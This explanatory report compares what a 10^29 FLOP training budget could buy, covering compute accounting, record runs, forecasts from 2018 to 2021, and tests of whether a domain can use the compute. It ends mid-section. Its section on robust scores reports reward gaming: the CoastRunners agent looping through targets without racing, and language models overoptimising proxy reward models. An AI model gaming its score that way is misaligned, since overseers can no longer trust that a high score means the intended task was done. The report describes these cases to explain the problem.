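# What to train with vastly more compute: games, language models or general agents

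## What a very large training run is, and the budget used here

A training run is one complete process of building an artificial intelligence system, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a neural network, a program made of many simple arithmetic units, until it does some task well. The largest run with a public estimate in 2026 took several thousand times as much arithmetic as the record run of 2017. If this growth continues, some developer will have to decide what to train with a hundred times more. It could train a player of games, a language model that learns from existing text, a language model that learns by trial and error on tasks, or a general learner that picks up many unrelated skills in simulated worlds. These options differ greatly in the data, machinery and time they need, and a developer can work out much about each before paying for it, using a few terms and one formula.

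### Inside a run

A network's parameters are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by. They start more or less random, and training sets them. The inputs come as tokens, which are units of text, image or action. A text token is often a piece of a word. A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps called updates. For each update, the computer runs the network on a batch of tokens and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. The lower the probability the network gave the correct token, the larger the error. The computer then works backward through the network to calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error. It makes those small changes and moves on to the next batch. A training run consists almost entirely of repeating this process. The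 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its translation network was trained for 300,000 updates with 25,000 tokens in each batch, according to *Estimation*, documentation from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps large public databases on AI systems.

Pretraining applies the loop to a large body of existing data, mostly text. The data contain the right answer at every position, so the model is corrected on every token.

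In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from scores instead of an answer key. It acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator, a software sandbox or a task, and the environment returns a score. One attempt, from start to score, is an episode. An update then makes the behaviour that earned higher scores more likely. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, a form of RL in which the agent's opponents are copies or past versions of itself, without any human games to start from. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) describes a run of 4.9 million such games. About halfway through, the program overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A game of Go can last a couple of hundred moves and ends in a single win or loss, which gives the program much less to learn from than a page of text would.

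Current language models are usually trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its flagship model of September 2026, lists both among the model's ingredients.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. The size of a run is the total number of them. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. Some older papers give sizes in petaflop/s-days. One of these is 10^15 operations a second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.)

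For a language model a short rule gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes out of the loop. On the way forward each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2. The way back costs about twice as much, because the computer has to trace the error both to each parameter and to the signal that came from the layer before, and that adds 4. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

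6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

The rule is approximate. For the small translation network, with 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, it gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from 62 million parameters in the token look-up tables, which the rule counts even though a look-up requires no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10^18. In a model the size of GPT-3, such tables hold a negligible share of the parameters.

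Other corrections matter more at the frontier. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so the compute estimate should count only the active parameters. RL also takes compute to generate the episodes the agent learns from. When a language model writes them, this adds roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, plus the compute needed to run the environment.

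Developers of closed models usually don't publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak the run achieves, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days. An A100's rated peak is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At a third of that, over 95 days, the total is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure, but its estimate rests on similar secondhand reports, so it isn't independent confirmation.

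When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI estimates a training run's total compute from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose totals Epoch knew. Epoch does not use this method for "reasoning" models, which use extra compute while answering and so may score higher than their training alone would predict.

All these figures are therefore very uncertain. Epoch AI groups its estimates into classes whose 90% intervals extend a factor of 3, 10 or about 30 in each direction, and it gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest class.

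### The largest runs so far

The available figure for GPT-6 Astra's training run, nearly 10^27 FLOP, comes from journalists. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) reports it but cautions that such numbers are estimates because the large companies don't disclose the details. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) credits the same number to the New York Times.

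A training run of 10^27 operations is at least plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. They were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each rated at a peak of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the usual precision. At 40% of peak, 100,000 of them would perform 10^27 operations in about four months.

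| Released | System | Kind | Training FLOP | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go player | 1.6 × 10^23 | OpenAI's 2018 analysis (1,860 petaflop/s-days), in Carey |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II player | about 10^23 | Rough reckoning from the hardware DeepMind described |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Language model | 3.15 × 10^23 | 6 × parameters × tokens |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Language model | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
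| February 2025 | Grok 3 | Language model | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Language model | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Language model | nearly 10^27 | New York Times, in Parekh |

From 2017 to 2019 the outstanding runs trained game players, and since 2020 they have trained language models. Epoch AI dates the crossover to around the middle of 2020. The gap then became very wide: in a search in mid-2025 for models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked specifically at game-playing systems and found none. (Why the record passed from games to language has to do with how much computation each domain can absorb.)

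The estimates in the bottom rows are the least certain. The Grok 4 estimate relies on public statements by its developer, xAI, that Epoch AI describes as often vague. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run, so it had not yet given a larger estimate for Astra or any other model. A closed model from Anthropic or Google could have used more compute without outsiders knowing.

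### How fast the record grows

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training run had grown 300,000-fold in the six years from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every three and a half months, or growing roughly elevenfold a year. Carey calculated that cost alone would end this growth within 3.5 to 10 years, and it did slow down. If the old rate had lasted until Astra's release, the record would now be above 10^32 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude higher than it is.

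Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year.

The estimates in the table suggest that growth may have slowed recently. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the record rose 22-fold in just under two years, which matches the trend of fivefold growth a year. From Grok 3 to Astra, it only doubled in about a year and a half, when the trend would have given more than tenfold growth. From GPT-4 to Astra, the average was about threefold a year. This is weak evidence of a slowdown because the figures come from different estimators, an error of a factor of 3 in any of them would change the result, and Epoch fits its trend to the top five models rather than the single largest. Still, multiplying Grok 3's compute by five each year already gives a figure above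 every public estimate for 2026.

### The reference budget

The budget for comparing the four candidates is 10^29 FLOP, spent over at most 270 days. That is about 100 times the estimated training compute of Astra and 200 times that of Grok 4. The increase from Astra is somewhat larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was a factor of 67. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Astra's release, it would reach 10^29 FLOP in the middle of 2029. At threefold a year, it would get there late in 2030.

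A training run of 10^29 FLOP is ambitious but plausible. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and the budget used here is 100 times larger. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the largest cluster costs $200 billion. In the conservative scenario, investment stalls at $30 billion per cluster, and a run of 10^29 FLOP would come much later, if at all.

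A hundredfold increase in computation also suits the question because, at that scale, a domain may run out of data or of anything left to learn. A tenfold increase would mostly produce a bigger version of what already exists, and many domains could use it easily. With a millionfold increase, hardly anything known about present chips and methods would still apply.

This report gives all four candidates the same budget for two reasons. First, they would use largely the same chips, and a developer that gives those chips to one run takes them from everything else it could do. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP "would be pretty irresponsible" at a time when it would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months. Second, unequal budgets would make the comparison misleading. Someone who compares a 10^27 FLOP language model with a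 10^23 FLOP game player, and concludes that language is the better use of computation, has confused the effect of the domain with a ten-thousandfold difference in compute. With the budget fixed, the candidates differ in how much they can learn from it and what gets in the way.

FLOP counts are still an imperfect way to compare training runs. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, though the 8-bit operation costs less. The count also leaves out the ordinary processors that run a game or simulator, and the people who write tasks and check answers. These omissions are fairly small for pretraining on text, but they may account for most of the difficulty in RL and simulated worlds, so runs with the same FLOP budget can cost different amounts of money.

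The budget does not settle the design either. By the rule of 6, 10^29 FLOP fixes the product of parameters and tokens at about 1.7 × 10^28, but not the split between them. A developer that kept GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need almost 10^17 tokens, more than 300,000 times what GPT-3 trained on. One that kept GPT-3's token count would need about 5.6 × 10^16 parameters. Neither makes sense, and finding a sensible split is a large part of sizing any of the four.

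The budget of 10^29 is also a much larger jump for some candidates than for others. For a language model, it is 100 times the compute of a run that has apparently taken place. For a game player, it is about 600,000 times the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, and at least 10,000 times that of any game player Epoch could find in mid-2025. The table has no row for a general learner in simulated worlds. Forecasts for a language model therefore require only moderate extrapolation and deserve more trust than forecasts for the other two, which require far more.

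## What forecasters of 2018 to 2021 expected to be built, and what was

Between 2018 and 2021, at least three people predicted what might come of training runs much larger than any they had seen. Ryan Carey started from a Go program, Andy Jones from GPT-3, and Daniel Kokotajlo from an imaginary budget a million times the reference budget of 10^29 FLOP. We can now check much of what they expected. Each made separate guesses about how much computation developers would use, when they would use it and what they would build, and could get one of these right and the others badly wrong.

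### Carey's milestones

Carey asked which milestones training compute would pass before its growth became unaffordable. He chose three, none of which depends on what the system is for.

"Human childhood" is the computation it takes to simulate a human brain for 18 years. Carey reasoned that a system with this much computation, and with learning methods, built-in knowledge and data as good as a person's, should be able to learn roughly what an 18-year-old can. Estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously. Those that the research project AI Impacts had collected ran from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so the median gives

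10^18 FLOP/s × 5.7 × 10^8 s ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

Carey states this as 7 million petaflop/s-days.

His next milestone allows for machines learning more slowly than people do. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed its predecessor. A person playing one game an hour would need 285 years to play that many, and simulating a brain for that long would take about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest milestone by far is a simulation of the evolution of nervous systems, with 10^25 neurons running for a billion years. It would take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is.

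A 2019 reply, *On AI and Compute*, argued that the median brain estimate was too high because many of the estimates behind it count the compute needed to simulate the brain as a physical object, rather than the useful computing the brain does. It favored figures such as Ray Kurzweil's 10^16 FLOP/s, which rests on comparing parts of the brain with software that does the same job. At that speed, a brain uses only 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP over a childhood. The reply predicted a training run of that size within five years, even if growth slowed.

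| Milestone | Brain speed (FLOP/s) | Training FLOP | First run with a public estimate that high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest estimate | 3 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^22 | AlphaGo Zero (2017) or earlier |
| Childhood, *On AI and Compute* | 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | GPT-4 (2023) |
| Childhood, Carey's median | 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | GPT-6 Astra (2026); Grok 4 (2025) came close |
| AlphaGo Zero's games | 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | None |
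| Evolution, lowest estimate | – | 3 × 10^41 | None |

If compute had kept growing tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero, a training run would have reached the median childhood milestone in 2021. Grok 4 came close in July 2025, roughly four years late, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is a language model, whereas Carey extrapolated from a system that played Go. The estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain enough that it may have reached the milestone, and the milestone is at least as uncertain. Carey says the median corresponds roughly to simulating 10^11 neurons at 1.2 million FLOP/s each, but the product of those numbers is 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, not 10^18. Using the smaller figure lowers the milestone to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which Grok 3 had well exceeded by February 2025.

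Carey foresaw that cost would end the trend, but it ended while spending was still far below the limits he estimated. He expected the price of the largest experiment to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. By 2021, an experiment at the median milestone would have cost between $3 billion and $11 billion. He thought a large technology company could spend up to $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the largest runs had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the three years before. Returning to the trend would have required a run 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion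 to $1.5 billion. Developers waited instead, and the price fell. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million.

It's harder to say what a system can do once it passes a milestone. Carey's childhood argument only works if the machine learns as efficiently as a child and from equally good data, and he didn't claim that any existing system did. Ben Garfinkel, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same trend, arguing that if recent progress had taken this much more computation than people realised, the algorithms were worse than people had thought. *On AI and Compute* estimated that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, already matched a blackbird in computation, yet the system was good at only a few board games. One commenter replied that blackbirds seemed far more impressive, since they cope with the open world and can't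 practise millions of times before they first meet a cat. The author agreed that they would rather have the blackbird.

### Jones's overhang

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones used "overhang" to mean a period when people could already build a far more capable system but haven't, because nobody has realised it's possible. He thought GPT-3 had just revealed one and would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

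His argument was mostly about budgets. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computation and $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, so any of them could have spent a billion dollars on a model 100 times larger. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from covering its costs.

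Jones then looked for anything besides money that might get in the way, and found several candidates but nothing he thought decisive:

- Data. He assumed that the need for text grows with the square root of computation, so a run 1,000 times the size of GPT-3's would call for about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books alone hold more than 10 trillion words.
- Chips. GPT-3 took about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. Several projects 100 times larger, all at once, could use up the supply.
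- Networking. Connecting 500,000 chips might require new algorithms, and testing those could take longer than a few months.
- The scaling curves. OpenAI's own research predicted that its trend would break at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 used. Jones suspected this came from experimenting on short passages of text.

Nine months later, nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase. Jones called his own post "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance of something ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold jump in that time was very unlikely. He had assumed that GPT-3 had shaken other people about as much as it had shaken him, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed the money was there, but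 said that persuading the people who controlled it was apparently much harder than he'd thought, and that he was "not unhappy about this".

The writer Gwern had predicted this in a reply to the original post. He argued that Google Brain was too practical to gamble on size for its own sake, and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, using the brain as a guide. Both, he said, lacked OpenAI's conviction that simple methods would keep improving with scale. Two years later he reported that both had moved a long way towards scaling.

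GPT-4, trained with 67 times the compute of GPT-3, came out in March 2023, more than two and a half years after Jones's post. Grok 3 reached about 1,500 times GPT-3's compute in February 2025. Jones was right about the kind of system but expected it years too early. His price estimates hold up well. He calculated $1,000 per petaflop/s-day from the chips in the usual GPT-3 cost estimate, and a floor of $25 from cheap gaming cards. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 work out at about $85 per petaflop/s-day.

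I think the main lesson is that whether a company can afford a large training run is a poor guide to when it will do one. Its budget limits the size of the run, but the timing also depends on whether the people with the money believe in the result. In 2020, hardly anyone who had a billion dollars to spend believed in it.

### Kokotajlo's five designs

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) explores what researchers could build with 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) more compute. In its scenario, a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, and researchers have until the end of 2020 to use the extra compute with the ideas of their own time. DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP for AlphaStar, so in this scenario it could use about 10^35.

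Kokotajlo, a philosopher, disputed a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Her median estimate was about 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, and he offered five designs to show why.

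OmegaStar is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, which brings it to about the size of a human brain. Each step of training then costs ten million times more. Larger networks seem to need less data to reach a given standard, so Kokotajlo takes 10^30 FLOP as the most it would cost to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. He then gives the network the same amount of training on every game in the Steam online store:

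30,000 games × 10^30 FLOP = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

Kokotajlo puts the compute for the games at 10^34, a tenth of the budget, but it's really three tenths, which doesn't weaken his argument. The network plays the games in rotation so that it doesn't forget the early ones, and he hopes that it will pick up general skills instead of 30,000 separate ones. With the rest of the budget, it learns to predict text, images and video. The reference budget of 10^29 would cover a tenth of one game at this size.

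Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model of 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 data points drawn from the world's text, audio and video. By the rule of 6, training takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP. The public then writes a library of functions for the model. Each is a prompt that does one job, such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones, scoring a text for accuracy, searching the web or clicking on a page. The model learns to call these functions and to write new ones. Functions chained together form what Kokotajlo calls a bureaucracy. To check an article, for example, one function extracts the factual claims, another writes a search query for each, and a third compares the results with the claims. The most ambitious bureaucracy is an agent that runs indefinitely, takes notes, makes plans and carries them out, and consults a text file to keep track of its goals.

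The last stage is selection. Kokotajlo runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copies the best with variations, and repeats this for 50,000 generations:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls × 10^17 parameters × 6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

A commenter pointed out that running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter, not 6, which lowers this figure to 5 × 10^34 and the compute for the whole design to roughly the budget. The same commenter noticed that the sum counts each call as one token. At a more realistic 1,000 tokens per call, selection alone would use 500 times the budget.

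Crystal Nights, named after a short story, would evolve intelligence in a virtual world the size of a planet. Cotra estimates that faithfully rerunning evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, so this design has to work with a millionth of that compute. Kokotajlo's shortcuts include starting with large-brained land animals, reducing how much food big brains require, and rewarding intelligence directly, for instance with monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a puzzle.

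Skunkworks puts the computation into engineering. Each simulation of a design gets a million times more detail, and the remaining factor of a million goes to a search that tries 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations. On a small scale, a search of this kind had already designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft. In tests on a mock-up, a pair of them reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a pair of the contractor's. A commenter who worked in aerospace replied that a lack of good measurements, for example of how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, often holds up simulation, and Kokotajlo largely agreed.

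Neuromorph copies a scanned human brain as closely as the scan allows and fills in the rest with plausible guesses. Simulating all the neurons takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, so a simulated year uses somewhat less than 10^25 FLOP. A search over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains brings the total to about 10^35 FLOP.

### What the fairy takes care of

In an edit to the essay, Kokotajlo added that memory, bandwidth and "all the ingredients of compute" also grow a trillionfold. The designs need this extra memory because GPT-7's parameters fill 200 petabytes at two bytes each, and just holding them would take 2.5 million H100 chips. If the calls within a bureaucracy happen one after another, the designs also need faster processors, because the selection stage of Amp(GPT-7) contains 5 × 10^12 calls in sequence and would take about 160 years at 1,000 calls a second. The fairy makes processors faster,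 but a real developer gets most of its extra computation by buying more of them, which doesn't make sequential calls finish sooner.

The essay also does not estimate whether the world's recordings and writings contain 10^17 data points. For text alone, supply is a serious limit at far smaller sizes. Kokotajlo later listed a shortage of data among the unknowns that might prove him wrong, and gave the whole category a 5% chance.

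*Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (2021), by Adam, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, objects that bandwidth has grown much more slowly than raw computing speed, so a trillionfold increase in everything is almost impossible. The reviewers wanted a rough estimate of how much of each resource every design would use. They also complained that Kokotajlo's essay never argues that so much computation will arrive soon. Kokotajlo replied that it doesn't have to, because Cotra's method treats how much computation transformative AI requires separately from how quickly computation becomes available, and he was addressing the first question. He estimated that raising Cotra's probability at 10^35 from 50% to 80%, with nothing else changed, would move her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

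### Inputs without outcomes

A reviewer commenting under the essay on the forum LessWrong praised its question but criticized its answers, because the five designs describe the inputs and leave readers to assume that the results would be impressive. The reviewer wrote that Skunkworks amounts to saying that more computation would presumably help with engineering simulations. For Amp(GPT-7), the reviewer worked out a miniature version on GPT-3's budget, with about 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations, each running for the equivalent of a day instead of three years. The essay gives no way to tell whether 1,600 generations would be enough, or for what, because it never connects a number of generations to anything the system could then do.

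Kokotajlo conceded much of this. He said he had lacked the space to argue that the designs would work, and had been uneasy about publishing detailed plans for powerful AI. The arguments he had in mind were that performance had improved predictably with scale, that AlphaStar's success at one game suggested success at many, and that Amp(GPT-7) would combine the strengths of neural networks and ordinary software. He had mainly wanted people to argue about the right question, and he invited anyone to explain why a particular design would fail.

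Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded to the invitation by questioning Neuromorph. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and simulating them for a day, over 100 generations of 100 worms, takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or $3 worth of computation. Shah asked why nobody had produced a convincing worm this way if the method works for people. Kokotajlo answered that Neuromorph only has to produce something competent, not a faithful copy, and that worms may be unusually hard because their genes can specify each of 302 neurons individually, which human genes can't do for a whole brain. Shah still expected many unsettled details, such as how to wire the neurons and feed them signals, and thought a search through all the possibilities would soon use up the computing budget. Kokotajlo continued to give Neuromorph better than even odds, though the lowest of the five, and after more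 such conversations he cut his overall figure from 90% to 80%.

The reviewer's objection weakens Kokotajlo's own case only a little, because he needs just one of the five designs to work. It matters much more to a developer with one budget to spend, who has to know what a thousand more games would add to OmegaStar and how that compares with using the same computation to train on text. The essay answers neither question.

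### What became of the designs

Agents of 2025 and 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, resemble parts of Amp(GPT-7). They search the web, run programs and edit files by calling tools, and they can write new tools for themselves. They can split a job into smaller ones and hand some to other copies of the model. They keep notes for later steps, and users give them standing instructions in a text file, much like the one Kokotajlo imagined for his bureaucracy.

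The selection stage went differently, with developers mostly improving the model itself through reinforcement learning on tasks. No developer has announced anything like 50,000 generations of competing bureaucracies. The computation used for this training has risen fast. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports xAI's statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as Grok 3.

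These agents run on models trained with around 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, at least a hundred million times less than Kokotajlo's budget. He may have greatly overestimated the compute this kind of agent requires, or GPT-7 might have been so much more capable that the resemblance is superficial. It's hard to tell which, because the essay doesn't specify what Amp(GPT-7) should be able to do.

The other four have not been built at anything like the intended scale. Engineers do combine simulation with automated search, so Skunkworks exists in a modest form, but no publicly known project has spent a frontier-sized budget on it. Nobody is known to have trained one network to AlphaStar's standard on thousands of commercial games, evolved minds in a planet-sized world, or searched through billions of simulated human brains. This is little evidence about whether the four would work, since no developer has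 had the 10^35 FLOP to try them.

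## Five tests for whether a domain can use the compute

A developer choosing between domains, such as a game or the world's text, can screen each with five tests, most of which need only small runs or arithmetic. A domain has to pass all five, because strength on one test doesn't make up for failing another. For example, an endless supply of games can't improve a program that already plays perfectly.

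### Does performance keep improving?

Performance follows a power law when each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the remaining error by the same factor. In symbols, with C for compute and a and b for constants that the developer measures:

error = a × C^(−b)

This relationship is a straight line on a chart where both axes go up in factors of ten. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in January 2020 that language models follow it with an exponent b of about 0.05, so ten times more compute removes about 11% of the error. The improvement is slow, but the trend held over many factors of ten.

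A saturating curve has a floor that no amount of compute gets below:

error = floor + a × C^(−b)

The table compares a power law with an exponent of 0.05 to an invented saturating curve with a floor of 0.7. Both start with an error of 1.

| Compute | Power law | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

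Nobody could tell them apart after the first tenfold increase, so a test over a narrow range of compute is of little use. The usual method is to train a series of small models with the same recipe, each several times larger than the last, fit a curve to the results of all but the largest, and check whether the curve predicts the largest model's result. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 says the company predicted the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A ten-thousandth of the reference budget is 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4, and would cost around $10 million at the price per FLOP of Grok 4's training.

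Every real domain eventually saturates. Even a perfect model of English can't predict the next digit of a stranger's phone number, so its loss has a floor above zero. The important question is how far above that floor a run of 10^29 FLOP would end.

Checkers fails the test because there is nothing left for more compute to improve. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program Chinook can no longer lose.

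A system's scores can stop rising because the test is too easy, even when the domain still leaves room to improve. Once a Go program beats every human, games against humans can no longer measure its progress, but it may still be getting better against its own past versions. A harder exam or a stronger opponent will show whether the limit is in the test or the domain.

Passing this test also tells a developer less than it seems to, because the curve predicts an error and not a list of skills. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that GPT-3's error fell about where the earlier curves said it would, while its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples came as a surprise. The standard benchmarks mostly missed this ability even after the model existed. (Reinforcement learning on language models has scaling curves of its own, which are less settled.)

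### Is there enough to learn from?

A run needs enough data or experience to last to the end, and the network has to keep learning something new from it. A developer can test the first condition by dividing the number of tokens or actions the run needs by the number they can get within 270 days.

Robots in the real world fail it. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 robots day and night for 270 days, each taking ten actions a second:

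10,000 × 2.3 × 10^7 s × 10 ≈ 2.3 × 10^12 actions

That is about eight times as many actions as GPT-3 had training tokens. By the rule of 6, a network would need 7 × 10^15 parameters, 40,000 times as many as GPT-3, to use 10^29 FLOP in one pass through them. A network of more practical size would have to go over the same recordings thousands of times, and it would learn less from each repeat. The recordings also hold less distinct data than the number of actions implies, because a robot's situation hardly changes in a tenth of a second.

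A developer can generate more actions by running a simulator on more computers, so game players pass the division test easily, but they can still fail on variety. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of CoinRun and Procgen, sets of simple video games whose levels a program generates. Agents that practised on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others. With thousands of levels, they began to cope with levels they had never seen. A developer can check for this by keeping some levels, games or documents out of training and comparing the agent's performance on them with its performance on the rest. If the gap is wide, more practice on the same material mostly produces memorisation.

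### Does the score survive hard optimisation?

Training raises a number that stands for what the developer wants. The two usually rise together at first, but with a great deal of training, the system may find unwanted ways to raise the number.

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles through them, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average and never finished the race. The game's score therefore fails this test as a measure of racing.

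To look for this kind of failure, a developer can keep a second, more trustworthy measure out of training and plot both as training goes on. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large network in place of a human judge and trained smaller networks, called proxies, to predict its judgements. Then they trained language models to score highly on the proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, while the large network's score rose for a while and then fell. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more judgements, allowed more optimisation before the two scores diverged.

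This test is unusual because a domain can pass it at one budget and fail it at a larger one. Training a hundred times more also means searching a hundred times more for flaws in the score. Winning at Go is a safe score at any budget, since the rules define a win. The error in predicting existing text is nearly as safe, because the model can't alter the text. But it measures prediction, so a model scores well for reproducing a common misconception.

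### Can the work be done in parallel?

Large budgets come from using more chips at once, so the work has to split into pieces that don't wait for each other. The limits are how much data one update can usefully take in and how long the agent must wait to learn whether an action was good.

**The critical batch size.** Each update follows a gradient, the list of how strongly a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Each example in the batch suggests a slightly different gradient. Averaging over a larger batch cancels out more of this disagreement, but once the average is accurate, adding examples hardly improves it. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI worked out where this happens in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). Their simplest formula is

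critical batch size ≈ tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, the average over all possible data, and |G|² is its squared length. Tr(Σ) measures the disagreement: it is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, added up over all parameters. Averaging over B examples leaves noise with a squared length of tr(Σ)/B. At the critical batch size, then, the noise is exactly as large as the signal. (A fuller version of the formula also allows for how sharply the error curves in each direction.)

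The consequences for a run are

updates needed = fewest possible × (1 + critical size / batch size)

data needed = least possible × (1 + batch size / critical size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the fewest possible updates and twice the least possible data. A batch ten times larger needs 45% fewer updates than that, or 1.1 times the minimum, but uses 11 times the least possible data. Beyond that point, doubling the number of chips again would hardly shorten the run.

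Measuring the critical size takes little compute. The squared length of a batch's gradient is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes is enough to solve for |G|² and tr(Σ). The critical size usually grows during training, because the signal shrinks as the easy improvements run out. It also tends to be larger for harder tasks. For recognising handwritten digits it is far below 100,000 images, so a cluster of 100,000 chips couldn't usefully give each chip even one image per update. *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, trained stably on batches of millions, and attributes this to the noise in its gradients. GPT-3's batches reached 3.2 million tokens. Dota 2 and language modelling could therefore both use a great many chips at once.

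**Horizon length.** Cotra's 2020 report, the source of the forecast that Kokotajlo disputed, uses this term for the time before an action's result is known. More exactly, it is the amount of experience a system has to go through, on average, before it can tell whether a change to its behaviour made things better or worse. Cotra multiplies the cost of training by it:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × horizon length × number of samples

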